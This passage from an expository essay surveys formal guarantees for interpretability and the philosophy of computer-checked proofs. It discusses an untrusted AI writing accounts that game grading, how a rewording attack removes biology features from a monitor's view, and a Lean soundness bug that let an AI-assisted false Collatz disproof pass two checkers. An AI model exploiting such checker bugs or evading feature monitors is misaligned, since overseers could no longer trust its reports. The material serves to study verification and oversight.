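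Gross and colleagues also counted how many values are looked up rather than explained in each proof. The exhaustive proof treats the network as an unexplained table of about a billion numbers, 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 values unexplained, and the sub-cubic proofs between 4,000 and 8,000. So the shorter proofs relied on more understanding, but they gave weaker guarantees because each simplification discards something the network does. Among sub-cubic proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely.

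They therefore suggest grading a mechanistic account by the proof it makes possible. A good account should give a strong guarantee from a short calculation. This avoids some of the problems with faithfulness scores, because nobody has to choose between zero and mean ablation.

Like any bound on accuracy, though, the theorem is only about outputs and does not prove the mechanism. The idea that the head favours larger numbers appears only in the proof, and the exhaustive proof establishes a stronger bound without it. A strong guarantee from a short proof is good evidence, though not proof, that the account behind it is roughly right, since a badly wrong account would probably have led to a useless bound.

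The method's best result is on longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained networks to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. The cubic proof guaranteed accuracies of 94.1, 91.4 and 88.4 per cent respectively, and took under two minutes for each network. Trying every input for 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, so the mechanism made it possible to prove a bound that exhaustive checking could not have established in practice. These networks still had one layer, one head and no MLP. The planned next step was a one-layer transformer with an MLP, trained on clock arithmetic.

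### Small errors with no pattern

Gross and colleagues single out an obstacle they call compounding structureless errors. In these networks, the errors grew inside a single attention head, not from layer to layer.

The head's scores form a table with 64 rows, one for each possible last number, and 64 columns, one for each number the head might attend to. The table is very close to rank one, which means that each entry is nearly a row value times a column value, as in a multiplication table. The row values are almost all the same, and the column values rise steadily. Singular values measure the strength of such patterns. In the network that the researchers examined most closely, the largest singular value is about 7,440 and the next is about 15, so "larger numbers get higher scores" describes the table very well.

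But the network stores the table indirectly, as four matrices whose product is the table, and multiplying them out is one of the computations that a shorter proof has to avoid. So Gross and colleagues extracted the strongest patterns from each matrix, calculated exactly what those contribute, and tried to bound the effect of the remainders, which look like noise.

The remainders matter to the extent that they can shift one number's score relative to another's. For comparison, increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 7.

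| Way of bounding the shift | Largest shift |
|---|---|
| Multiply out the remainders and look | 1.85 |
| The best shortcut they found | 5.7 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 |
| Largest singular values of the four remainders, multiplied together | 43 |
| The shortcut repeated through all four matrices | 97 |
| Overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four remainders, multiplied together | 2,732 |

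Every figure after the first is a correct upper limit on the same quantity. A shift of 1.85 is too small to make the head prefer a number to the next one up. With a limit of 43, the proof can't rule out the head preferring a number to one that is six higher. The scores for the numbers 0 to 63 span only about 440, so with a limit of 2,732 the proof establishes nothing about which number the head prefers.

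Multiplying the four sizes together would be accurate only if each matrix's errors pointed in the direction that the next matrix magnifies most. They don't, but nobody has found a short explanation of why, so a short proof has to allow for the possibility. With the limit of 97, and a treatment of the direct path that takes equally little computation, the guaranteed accuracy fell to about 0.28.

The first row of the table is the most relevant to an argument about unreadable accounts. Multiplying out the matrices proves that the errors stay small. No person would want to read that proof, but a computer produces it in an instant, so its length is no obstacle, just as it was none for the Riemann proof. In larger networks, however, a proof can be too long for computers as well. An MLP puts a function such as max(0, x) between its matrices, so they can't be multiplied into a single product, and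 the number of cases can double with every unit. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short, readable reason why noise doesn't build up. If so, a proof would be either weak or impossibly long.

### Circuits that match throughout a region

Another approach starts from existing software called neural network verifiers. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden kind of output, and tries to prove that no input in the region leads to such an output. Verifiers usually calculate limits on the network's outputs across the whole region, so they can cover infinitely many inputs at once.

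Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to find circuits. Their first guarantee is

‖C(z) − M(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within ε of one of the chosen inputs

where M is the network and C is the circuit, with everything outside the circuit held at a constant such as 0. To check this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then ask the verifier whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than δ.

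The second guarantee concerns the choice of ablation. It covers only the chosen inputs, but lets the parts outside the circuit take any combination of values that some input in a given region would produce. The circuit's output must stay within δ of the network's for every such combination. Resample ablation tests only a few of them.

The search for a circuit starts with the entire network and removes one part at a time. A part stays out only if the verifier can still prove the guarantee without it.

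Hadad and colleagues tested this on small image networks like those used in verification researchers' annual competition. The parts were single neurons for handwritten digits and filters for the other three sets of images. A filter detects one small pattern anywhere in an image. The table compares the certified circuits with those the same search finds when it tests only a sample of inputs.

| Images | Sampled circuits that meet the first guarantee | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Time per certified circuit |
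|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the certified circuits meet the guarantee by design, because the search keeps only what the verifier accepts. The main finding is that most of the sampled circuits failed it. They matched the network on the inputs that the search had tried but differed from it on some nearby input, which a few extra parts would have prevented. Circuits chosen with zero or mean ablation did somewhat better on the second guarantee, but 37 to 67 per cent of them still failed.

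The guarantee for a certified traffic-sign circuit covers only slightly altered versions of the chosen pictures, and a different photograph of a stop sign is normally far outside that region. The guarantee also compares only outputs, so it does not prove how the network recognises a stop sign.

An example that Hadad and colleagues use for another purpose shows that a verifier cannot determine which of several matching circuits a network uses. The network XORs the outputs of six parts, which compute y, x, x, x XOR y, x XOR y and 0. The two copies of x cancel, as do the two copies of x XOR y, so the network always outputs y. The first part alone is therefore a circuit that matches the network on every input. The second and fourth parts together also match it, because x XOR (x XOR y) = y, and removing either part breaks the match. A verifier would certify both circuits with δ = 0.

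Their own purpose was to distinguish senses of "minimal". The pair is minimal in the sense that neither part can be removed, while the single part is the smallest possible circuit. They looked for groups of parts such that removing a whole group always breaks a guarantee. Every certified circuit must contain at least one part from each group, which sets a lower limit on its size. Some of their image circuits were exactly that small, which proved that no smaller circuit would meet both guarantees. Even then, the smallest adequate circuit need not be the one the network relies on, since the network in the XOR example uses all six parts.

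The method is limited by what verifiers can handle, and the networks in these tests are tiny compared with language models. Hadad and colleagues expect the method to apply more widely as verifiers improve.

### Circuits that survive a change of examples

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a different guarantee, which concerns how much a circuit depends on the examples used to find it. Researchers usually find a circuit from a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and a slightly different set can lead to a very different circuit. The new method drops each example with a probability of 60 per cent, runs an ordinary circuit-finding program on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies that a part of the network belongs in the circuit if the part appears in more than 95 per cent of the runs, and that it does not belong if it is missing from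 more than 95 per cent. Otherwise the method abstains, and the part is left out of the circuit.

According to the theorem, with 99.9 per cent confidence, every certified decision remains the same for any set of examples that differs from the original by at most r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Here τ is the threshold, 0.95, and p is the chance of dropping an example, 0.6. The formula gives 1.17, so r is 1. By default, the guarantee for an image circuit therefore allows for a change to only one photograph. With more examples and a higher chance of dropping each one, Anani and colleagues reached an r as high as 59.

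The formula supports slightly less than the theorem states. Suppose the circuit-finding program includes a certain part whenever at least one of six particular photographs is in the set. That part will appear in 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95.3 per cent, of runs, so the method certifies it. If someone deletes one of the six photographs, the figure drops to 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92.2 per cent, and the method abstains, so a single deletion has changed a certified decision. The formula does guarantee that a certified part would still appear in more than half of the runs.

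The method runs an existing program many times instead of using a verifier, so it works on much larger networks than Hadad and colleagues could use. The tests included ResNet-101, an image classifier with 101 layers, and GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. For the sentences about Mary and John, the certified circuit in GPT-2 had 58 per cent fewer connections than the uncertified one and was just as accurate.

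This kind of stability is useful, since a circuit that changes with every new photograph can hardly explain much. But a stable circuit isn't necessarily a true account of the model. In the circuit for digital watches, the method abstained on neurons that responded to hands and wrists, which appear in only some pictures of watches. If every picture had shown a wrist, the wrist neurons would probably have appeared in nearly every run, and the method would have certified them. Anani and colleagues write that their circuits "provably reflect the concept", but the theorem proves nothing about what a circuit reflects. They are more careful in their impact statement, where they warn against taking a certified circuit for a complete account of the model.

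One of their best results also shows how far a stable circuit can be from a faithful one. ImageNet-A is a collection of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. The full network, ResNet-101, classified 7 per cent of the test images correctly, while the certified circuits classified 94 per cent correctly, so their outputs must have differed from the network's on at least 87 per cent of the images. The test may also overstate the circuits' accuracy, because each circuit was tested only on images of its own class. A circuit that always output "crocodile" would have scored 100 per cent on crocodiles.

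### Replacement networks in language models

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) is the work closest to current interpretability practice. It studies published sparse autoencoders and transcoders for models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters, from five families: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a version of Qwen.

They began with attacks, which need no proofs. They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose a word in each, and listed the 20 most active features at that word. Then they looked for the rewording of the earlier part of the sentence that would change the list most. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of 20 that share ten features have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. These are the results for the worst layer of each sparse autoencoder.

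| Model | One synonym | Synonyms throughout | Full rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.27 means that the two lists share eight or nine features, and 0.05 means that they share about two.

However, the attacks were not limited to activations from real sentences. Ladner and Althoff recorded the model's activations for several rewordings, noted the lowest and highest value of each coordinate, and searched the box between those limits. If two rewordings put a pair of coordinates at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), which perhaps no sentence would produce. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, so the box could contain a great many such points.

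This affects how to read the paper's most striking example, a question about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment available online. Four of the question's top eight features in Gemma 2 concern biology. The attack removed all four at a point that an optimiser had found inside the box, but the paper presents this as the effect of a small synonym change, such as "somebody" for "someone". The example doesn't show that typing "somebody" would hide the biology from a person monitoring the features.

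For proofs, on the other hand, the box is an advantage, because a guarantee for the whole box also covers every rewording used to build it. The theorem for a sparse autoencoder S has the form

‖h − S(h)‖ ≤ δ for every h in the box

where the double bars stand for the largest error in any single coordinate. For a transcoder, the theorem compares its output with that of the MLP block it replaces. This is the claim about a matching replacement with every choice made except one: Ladner and Althoff call a replacement faithful if δ is "sufficiently small", and give no figure.

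They prove that their procedure is sound, meaning that whenever it reports a limit, the limit holds throughout the box. They used Lean to check the steps they added to an existing verification method. The calculations run in CORA, a MATLAB toolbox, and the soundness proof assumes that CORA's method is sound too. Running the procedure on one sentence at one layer typically takes about a minute and a half on a laptop.

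For each layer, Ladner and Althoff report the largest error an attack found and the smallest limit the verifier could prove, so the true worst case is somewhere between the two. At layer 1 of GPT-2, the proven limit for the sparse autoencoder was typically below 1, about as much as the attacks changed the activations. Both figures rose in later layers, so the increase is not just a result of the verifier overestimating the error. They doubt that features in those layers still allow a meaningful interpretation.

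They then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a penalty on the range of errors that the verifier could not exclude. One test used boxes that extend equally far in every coordinate.

| Distance from centre to side of box | Median proven limit, original | Median proven limit, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

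With boxes built from rewordings, which are presumably narrower in most coordinates, retraining cut the limit by about 90 per cent, to a median of about 50. The guarantee is still very loose. In a typical test sentence, rewording moved no coordinate more than about 0.7 from the middle of its range, so an autoencoder could miss every difference between the rewordings and stay well within the limit.

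The verifier can also prove that a top-20 feature stays on the list if fewer than 20 others could overtake its lowest value anywhere in the box. For GPT-2's layer 6, only two or three of the 20 passed this test, even after retraining. The verifier could not rule out that each of the other 17 or 18 drops off the list somewhere in the box. But the box includes points no sentence may ever reach, so this doesn't show that those features disappear when someone rewords the sentence.

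Ladner and Althoff add that the autoencoder may not be the cause. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of cases. If the model's computation changes, a faithful replacement should show different features, so an unchanged list would be a defect. They give the example of an imaginary replacement whose features never change, which would have a perfect overlap score but no value as an account. Repeating the tests only on rewordings that leave the model's prediction unchanged would help to separate the autoencoder's effect from changes in the model's computation, though a model can also reach the same prediction in different ways.

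Even when δ is small, a replacement might have no feature for some dangerous concept, so someone reading its features would never see that concept.

Each guarantee also covers only one layer. Ladner and Althoff build each layer's box from activations recorded at that layer, and do not prove that the earlier layers keep the activations inside it. A guarantee about the whole model would require proof that everything one block can produce fits inside the next block's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the current boxes are about five times too small for that. Larger boxes are possible, but the proven limits grow much faster than the boxes. In the test using boxes with equal sides, making the box five times as wide raised the retrained autoencoder's limit from 95 to 18,102.

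## In what sense claims about a trained network are empirical

The proofs about circuits and sparse autoencoders all concern fixed weights and inputs that researchers chose, so none of them can establish how next year's users will phrase their questions. Mathematics looks clearly different, because nobody has to observe the world to find out whether a theorem is true. But some philosophers have argued since the 1970s that mathematicians who use computers do rely on observation, because their results depend on a physical machine having worked. If so, the Riemann proof and a well-tested account of a network might rest on the same kind of evidence.

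### Did the four-colour theorem make mathematics empirical?

Philosophers call knowledge a priori if its justification does not depend on observation, and empirical, or a posteriori, if it does. A person can prove by reasoning alone that there is no largest prime number, but someone has to measure Mont Blanc to find out its height.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour theorem was the first mathematical theorem known a posteriori. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. A traditional proof is convincing, surveyable and, in principle, formalizable. Appel and Haken's proof is convincing and formalizable, but it isn't surveyable, because nobody could work through its calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians instead trust a computer to do them, and their confidence in the computer depends on facts about the world. On this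 argument, running the program is therefore an experiment, and the theorem depends on its result.

According to *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics*, those facts are that the program is correct and the hardware has no defects. The mathematician Oscar Lanford went further. In a remark quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), he required anyone who uses a computer in a proof to prove the program correct and to understand how the machine rounds numbers and how its operating system works.

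Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that none of this was new. Calculation has an empirical side whether a person or a machine does it. Someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers on paper has to get a hundred small products right and copy them correctly, and trusts that they have done so. On their view, the four-colour theorem's proof simply involves much more calculation than earlier proofs.

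Paul Teller objected that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A brilliant mathematician's argument does not become a different kind of argument because a reader cannot follow it. Likewise, a correct proof by a computer is a proof in the old sense, and only the way people verify it has changed.

Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know a theorem proved by computer only a posteriori, but denied that this makes it less certain. A computer's report that it has found a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's. When a proof assistant's kernel checked the proof of Kepler's conjecture, the run was a physical event, but it was much better evidence than the opinion of the referees, who were 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct. So whether a claim is empirical does not determine how strong the evidence for it is.

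### Memory, thermometers and opaque programs

The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that computer proofs can give a priori knowledge. He compared the computer with memory. A mathematician who proves a lemma in the morning and uses it in the afternoon relies on remembering the proof. If that counted as an experiment on the mathematician's brain, every long proof would be empirical. Burge answers that memory only keeps the morning's reasoning available. In a passage quoted in Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, he writes that such a process "introduces no subject matter" and adds no force to the justification. The mathematician's conclusion follows from the lemma, and "my memory is reliable" is not one of the premises. A mathematician may rely on memory unless there is reason to doubt it.

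Trusting a thermometer, unlike trusting memory, means going beyond reasoning. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, agree with Burge that Appel and Haken's computer was more like memory than like a thermometer. It tested each pattern by a method Appel and Haken understood, and in principle they could have said at any moment which pattern it was testing and how. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent.

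Burge later gave up a related claim, that people can know something purely a priori because someone else has told them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he came to see this as a large mistake, because the listener first has to perceive the words. The same reasoning seems to apply to a computer's output, which somebody has to read. If so, knowledge from a computer proof is at least slightly empirical. But a computer proof still differs from a thermometer reading, because the program carries out reasoning while the thermometer responds to the air.

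None of this helps with a program whose method nobody understands. Duede and Davey imagine a neural network that classifies maps by whether they need more than four colours. It has made no errors in tests, and it classifies all of Appel and Haken's patterns as passing. That result would be strong evidence, but only because of the network's track record. We couldn't say that the network had done our reasoning for us, because we wouldn't know how it reached the result.

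Duede and Davey's solution is a transparent checker. They argue that if an opaque AI writes out a formal proof and a checker that people understand accepts it, people can know the theorem a priori, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read. If the AI only reports that it has a proof, people must again rely on its track record. Duede and Davey wrote this two years before the Riemann proof, but it describes that case well.

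Separating finding a proof from checking it also resolves much of Tymoczko's worry. Since Gonthier's formal proof, a reader has had to trust only the checker and the machine running it.

### A search that its author called experimental

The search for a projective plane of order 10 was closer to an experiment than the four-colour proof was. Such a plane would have 111 points and 111 lines, and could be written as a table with a row for each line and a column for each point. An entry is 1 if the line passes through the point and 0 if not. Each row and column must contain eleven 1s, and no four 1s may form the corners of a rectangle, because two lines would then meet twice. The search was meant to determine whether such a table exists.

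There are far too many tables to try, so mathematicians first narrowed the problem down. Take any selection of rows and add them column by column, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The result is another row of 0s and 1s, and its weight is the number of 1s in it. If w₁₂ is the number of different rows of weight 12 that can arise in this way, and so on, then every plane of order 10 must satisfy

w₁₉ = 141w₁₂ − 27w₁₅ + 7w₁₆ + 24,675

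*Can We Trust the Machine?* (Bright 2026) recounts that computer searches in the 1970s and 1980s showed that w₁₂, w₁₅ and w₁₆ would all have to be 0 if the plane existed. The equation then requires w₁₉ to be 24,675. But in the last search, Clement Lam and colleagues found that w₁₉ would also have to be 0, so the plane cannot exist.

That search took about two years on one computer and three months on a Cray-1A supercomputer. It tried to extend each of several hundred thousand partly filled tables. In *Is This Really the End?*, Lam called the outcome "only an experimental result" and wanted an independent check or, better still, a theoretical explanation. He knew that programming mistakes were easy to make. The Cray was also known to make about one undetected memory error per thousand hours, so he expected two or three during the search. His team found one by chance when they reran some cases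 after a breakdown and the figures for one case changed.

Lam estimated how much these errors mattered. Suppose that a plane exists and that only one of half a million starting tables leads to it. The chance that one of three random errors affects that table is six in a million. But a plane would have 24,675 rows of weight 19, each of which gives a starting table, and these tables are unlikely to all be equivalent. If just two different tables lead to the plane, the errors would have to affect both, and the chance of that is about one in 40 billion.

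A scientist might reason this way about a faulty instrument, and the reasoning works for faults that occur at random. But a programming mistake can affect every case of the same type. Bright, Cheung and colleagues found signs of such a mistake when they repeated the work with a SAT solver (*A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, 2020). The starting tables fall into 45 classes, and the new counts differed from Lam's in eight of them. Here are three of the eight, with the total for all 45.

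| Class | Starting tables, 1989 | Starting tables, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5,958 | 8,040 |
| 39 | 1,010 | 505 |
| 66 | 662 | 168 |
| All 45 classes | 639,624 | 639,075 |

A count that is too high may be harmless, since the program could have searched the same table twice in different forms. Class 16 is more worrying because, if the published count reflects what the program searched, the program missed about 2,000 tables, any of which might have led to a plane. The errors nearly cancel, so the totals differ by less than 0.1 per cent, and comparing only the totals would have seemed reassuring. Nobody can find the cause now, because the original code and data no longer exist.

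An independent search in 2011 had also found no plane, but its total matched neither of the other two. Bright reports that its results ruled out a certain partial plane with 51 columns. The SAT solver found that partial plane. So both earlier searches apparently contained errors, even though they reached the right answer.

The SAT solver's certificates for the last case take up about 110 tebibytes, and *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020) adds about another terabyte for w₁₆. Finding the proofs for the last case took roughly 16,600 processor-hours, and checking them about 33,000. Checking is worth the time because a search program that skips a branch by mistake may leave no sign of it, and the check fails if a branch is missing from the certificate.

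Bright notes that people still have to trust that the conditions given to the solver describe the original problem correctly, and he hopes someone will eventually verify this in a system like Lean. He and his colleagues also rely on some earlier theory that has no formal proof.

Whether a projective plane of order ten exists was always a mathematical question. In 1989 the evidence was experimental, and by 2020 a checker had replaced most of it, although nothing about projective planes had changed. A claim can therefore be mathematical even when all the evidence for it comes from experiments. It makes sense to ask whether a certificate could ever settle a claim about a neural network.

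### A network with frozen weights is a finite function

A certificate could settle some claims about a trained network. Once training is over, the weights are fixed and determine what a language model does with each input. The number of possible inputs is finite because the model accepts a limited number of word-pieces from a fixed vocabulary. "This model never gives a probability above one half to the word 'Paris' after a prompt of twenty word-pieces" is therefore a mathematical statement. A computer could in principle decide it by trying all 10¹⁰⁰ prompts, although no real computer could finish.

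Researchers could try every input to the small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, so the average accuracy of 99.92 per cent is the result of a calculation, with no sampling error. Claims about a network's insides can be just as definite, because the weights determine the value of an activation on a particular input and the effect of a particular ablation on a fixed list of inputs.

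Saying exactly which function a network computes takes some care. Chatbots usually choose each word at random, so the weights determine only the probabilities, unless the random choices are counted as part of the input. Rounding can also make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the other 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem, and different machines may add numbers in different orders. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe experiments on networks as perfectly reproducible, which is true only if such details stay the same.

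When researchers run an ablation on 10,000 prompts and report how often the answer changes, they are using an experimental method on a mathematical object, as Lam did. But Lam's program was meant to cover every case, while 10,000 prompts are a tiny sample of all possible prompts.

### What the weights do not determine

Other claims would remain uncertain even if a computer could run a model on every possible input. One is how often the model will make mistakes in use, which depends on what people ask it. The small transformers are almost always right when all inputs are equally likely. But someone who used one to find the highest of four dice would give it only the very small numbers that it copies badly, and would probably get many wrong answers. The proved bounds on its accuracy would still be true, because they assume that all inputs are equally likely.

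Whether a feature's label is correct also depends partly on facts about the world. The weights determine how active a feature is on a given text, but not whether "deception" is the right name for it. Suppose a feature is highly active on 200 passages from novels and court reports in which somebody lies. It might be responding to lying, to accusations, or to reported speech. One way to tell is to test it on a friendly letter that contains a lie but gives no hint of it. Somebody has to know that the letter contains a lie, and that may depend on facts outside the text, such as whether its author was ill last Tuesday.

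The system in use may also differ from the one researchers studied. An auditor could compare a file of weights with the official copy byte for byte, as Sutherland did with Mathlib, but that would not show which file a company's servers were running, or what instructions and tools the company had added. Companies also compress weights to save memory, which can change a model's outputs. Suppose part of a network outputs yes when 0.34a − 0.31b is above zero. If a and b are both 1, the result is 0.03 and the output is yes. Rounding the weights to one decimal place gives 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, which changes the output to no, so a proof about the original weights does not apply to the rounded ones.

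Retraining changes the weights much more. Two networks can learn to compute XOR by different methods, so an account of one may be wrong about the other. Training is itself a calculation, and repeating it with the same data, starting weights and settings would produce the same network. But nobody can yet calculate the result of next year's training run, partly because people have not written some of the text it will use.

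This matters more when checking again takes more work. A researcher can update the bounds on the small transformers after retraining just by repeating the calculation, which takes minutes at most. An account with millions of labelled features is harder to update, because a new version of the model may have different features and the old labels might not fit them.

### Three thousand tests without a failure

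Since nobody can run a language model on every input, testers usually estimate its failure rate from a sample. Suppose they run 3,000 independent tests, drawn at random from the kind of requests the model will receive, and it fails none of them. The real failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of passing all 3,000 tests is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If a model's failure rate is 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent tests is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. At any higher failure rate, a clean result would be less likely. Statisticians therefore put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A model within that limit could still fail a million times in a billion uses.

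For larger numbers of tests, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that. A limit of 0.1 per cent may be good enough for a failure that would be a nuisance, but it is hardly any reassurance for one that could kill people.

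The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the testers wrote 300 requests and reworded each one nine times, and the model treats all ten versions alike, they have in effect run only 300 tests, and the limit is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

Another assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose a model fails in 0.01 per cent of short conversations and 2 per cent of long ones. If one test conversation in a hundred is long, the overall failure rate in testing is about 0.03 per cent. If 30 in a hundred real conversations are long, the same model fails in about 0.6 per cent of them overall, which is about twenty times as often. People who are trying to make the model fail choose inputs that are even less like a random sample, as in the case of the secret password.

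The same arithmetic applies to training runs. If somebody examined all 151 transformers that Gross and colleagues trained and found the same method in each, up to about 2 per cent of other random seeds could still produce networks that use a different one.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

Someone might object that mathematics is in the same position. Every check of the Riemann proof was a physical event that relied on hardware. *What is a Theorem?* (2017) calls theorems that people accept on such grounds "empirical theorems". It argues that the only remedy for doubt about one run of a checker is another run, which is another physical experiment. Even the foundations of mathematics rest partly on experience. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe them as "(empirically) secure", presumably because a century of use has not revealed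 a contradiction. On this view, mathematicians and interpretability researchers all have fallible evidence, and mathematicians just have more of it.

The objection is correct for claims about a frozen network on a fixed set of inputs. A proved bound on a small transformer's accuracy is a mathematical result like the four-colour theorem, and accepting either one means trusting that a computer worked properly. For such claims, Premise 3 faces the difficulties already described, which are choosing a specification and finding a proof that a computer can finish checking. The fact that networks are empirical objects adds no further difficulty.

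The objection fails for claims about a model in use, because repeating a check does not remove the main doubt. Suppose three proof checkers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three accept it is one in a billion. Real checkers may share some faults, but each additional one that works differently still reduces the doubt. By contrast, if testers repeat the same 3,000 tests on a frozen model under identical conditions, they get the same results, and the upper limit on the failure rate stays at 0.1 per cent. Only new tests can lower that limit, and no amount of computation can show that those tests resemble what users will do next year.

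The two kinds of claim also differ in how they can turn out to be wrong. If someone found an error in the Riemann proof that every checker had missed, mathematicians would have been wrong to accept it in November 2026. But the claim that a model fails in fewer than one conversation in a thousand can be true in March and false in April without anyone having made a mistake, for example because the company updated the model or a new group of people started using it.

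Disagreements about proofs and about trained networks are also settled differently. In 2011 Edward Nelson announced that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other. As Klowden and Tao recount, others found a subtle flaw in his argument, and he accepted this and withdrew the claim. Two researchers who disagree about whether a feature in a network represents deception might agree on every activation they have recorded. To settle the question, they would need new examples and some agreement about which of them were deceptive.

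A machine could still check part of a claim about a model in use, but the claim would have to be conditional, such as "if the weights are these and requests arrive in these proportions, the model fails at most once in 10,000 requests". Engineers similarly calculate the load a beam can carry from the strength of its steel, and test samples of the steel separately. For a model, people would have to confirm which weights were running and keep sampling real requests, because the weights or the mix of requests could change after the proof was finished.

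## Whether an account written by an untrusted AI can be checked

Only an AI is likely to write a complete account of a large network, and the people who rely on the account may have little reason to trust the AI. It could make mistakes, or it could have learned in training to write whatever earns a high grade. Mathematicians are in a similar position when an AI produces a proof too long to read, but they can accept the proof without deciding whether to trust the AI.

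### Why the author of a proof doesn't matter

A proof checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a statement that does not follow from the axioms, however careless or dishonest the proof's author is. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) rely on this property in a project that uses AI to prove cryptographic software correct. Lean's kernel checks every proof, they write, "so AI output cannot compromise soundness".

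A sound proof checker would reject every supposed proof of a false statement, even if an AI submitted a million of them. A test that wrongly passes 5 per cent of false claims can be good enough for a single honest attempt, but it is useless against a dishonest author who keeps trying. If the author makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent.

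The protection covers only what the statement requires. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Lean's creator, de Moura, gives a toy example in which the challenge is to supply a number and prove that it is greater than 37. The solution supplies 38, which is valid even if the challenger wanted a much larger number, because the challenge did not require one.

### A false disproof that two checkers accepted

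The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and the separately written checker nanoda accepted it, but it was not a valid proof.

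de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. A type in Lean can have parameters, as "list of A" has the parameter A. A phantom parameter is one that the type's contents never mention. When the kernel processed certain nested definitions, it built an auxiliary type in which the phantom parameters no longer appeared, so it never checked them. An author could put an invalid expression there and use it to derive a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

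nanoda did check the parameters, but Kumar's proof had passed a week-old version with an unrelated bug, which someone had already reported and fixed. The expression that the kernel failed to inspect was one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because it copies the kernel's treatment of these definitions.

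More bugs came to light that summer. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three that AI adversarial testing uncovered. Ilunga's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another bug, this one outside the kernel, in Lean's text-handling code. It made a nonsensical proof of a few lines appear with the blue ticks of a checked one.

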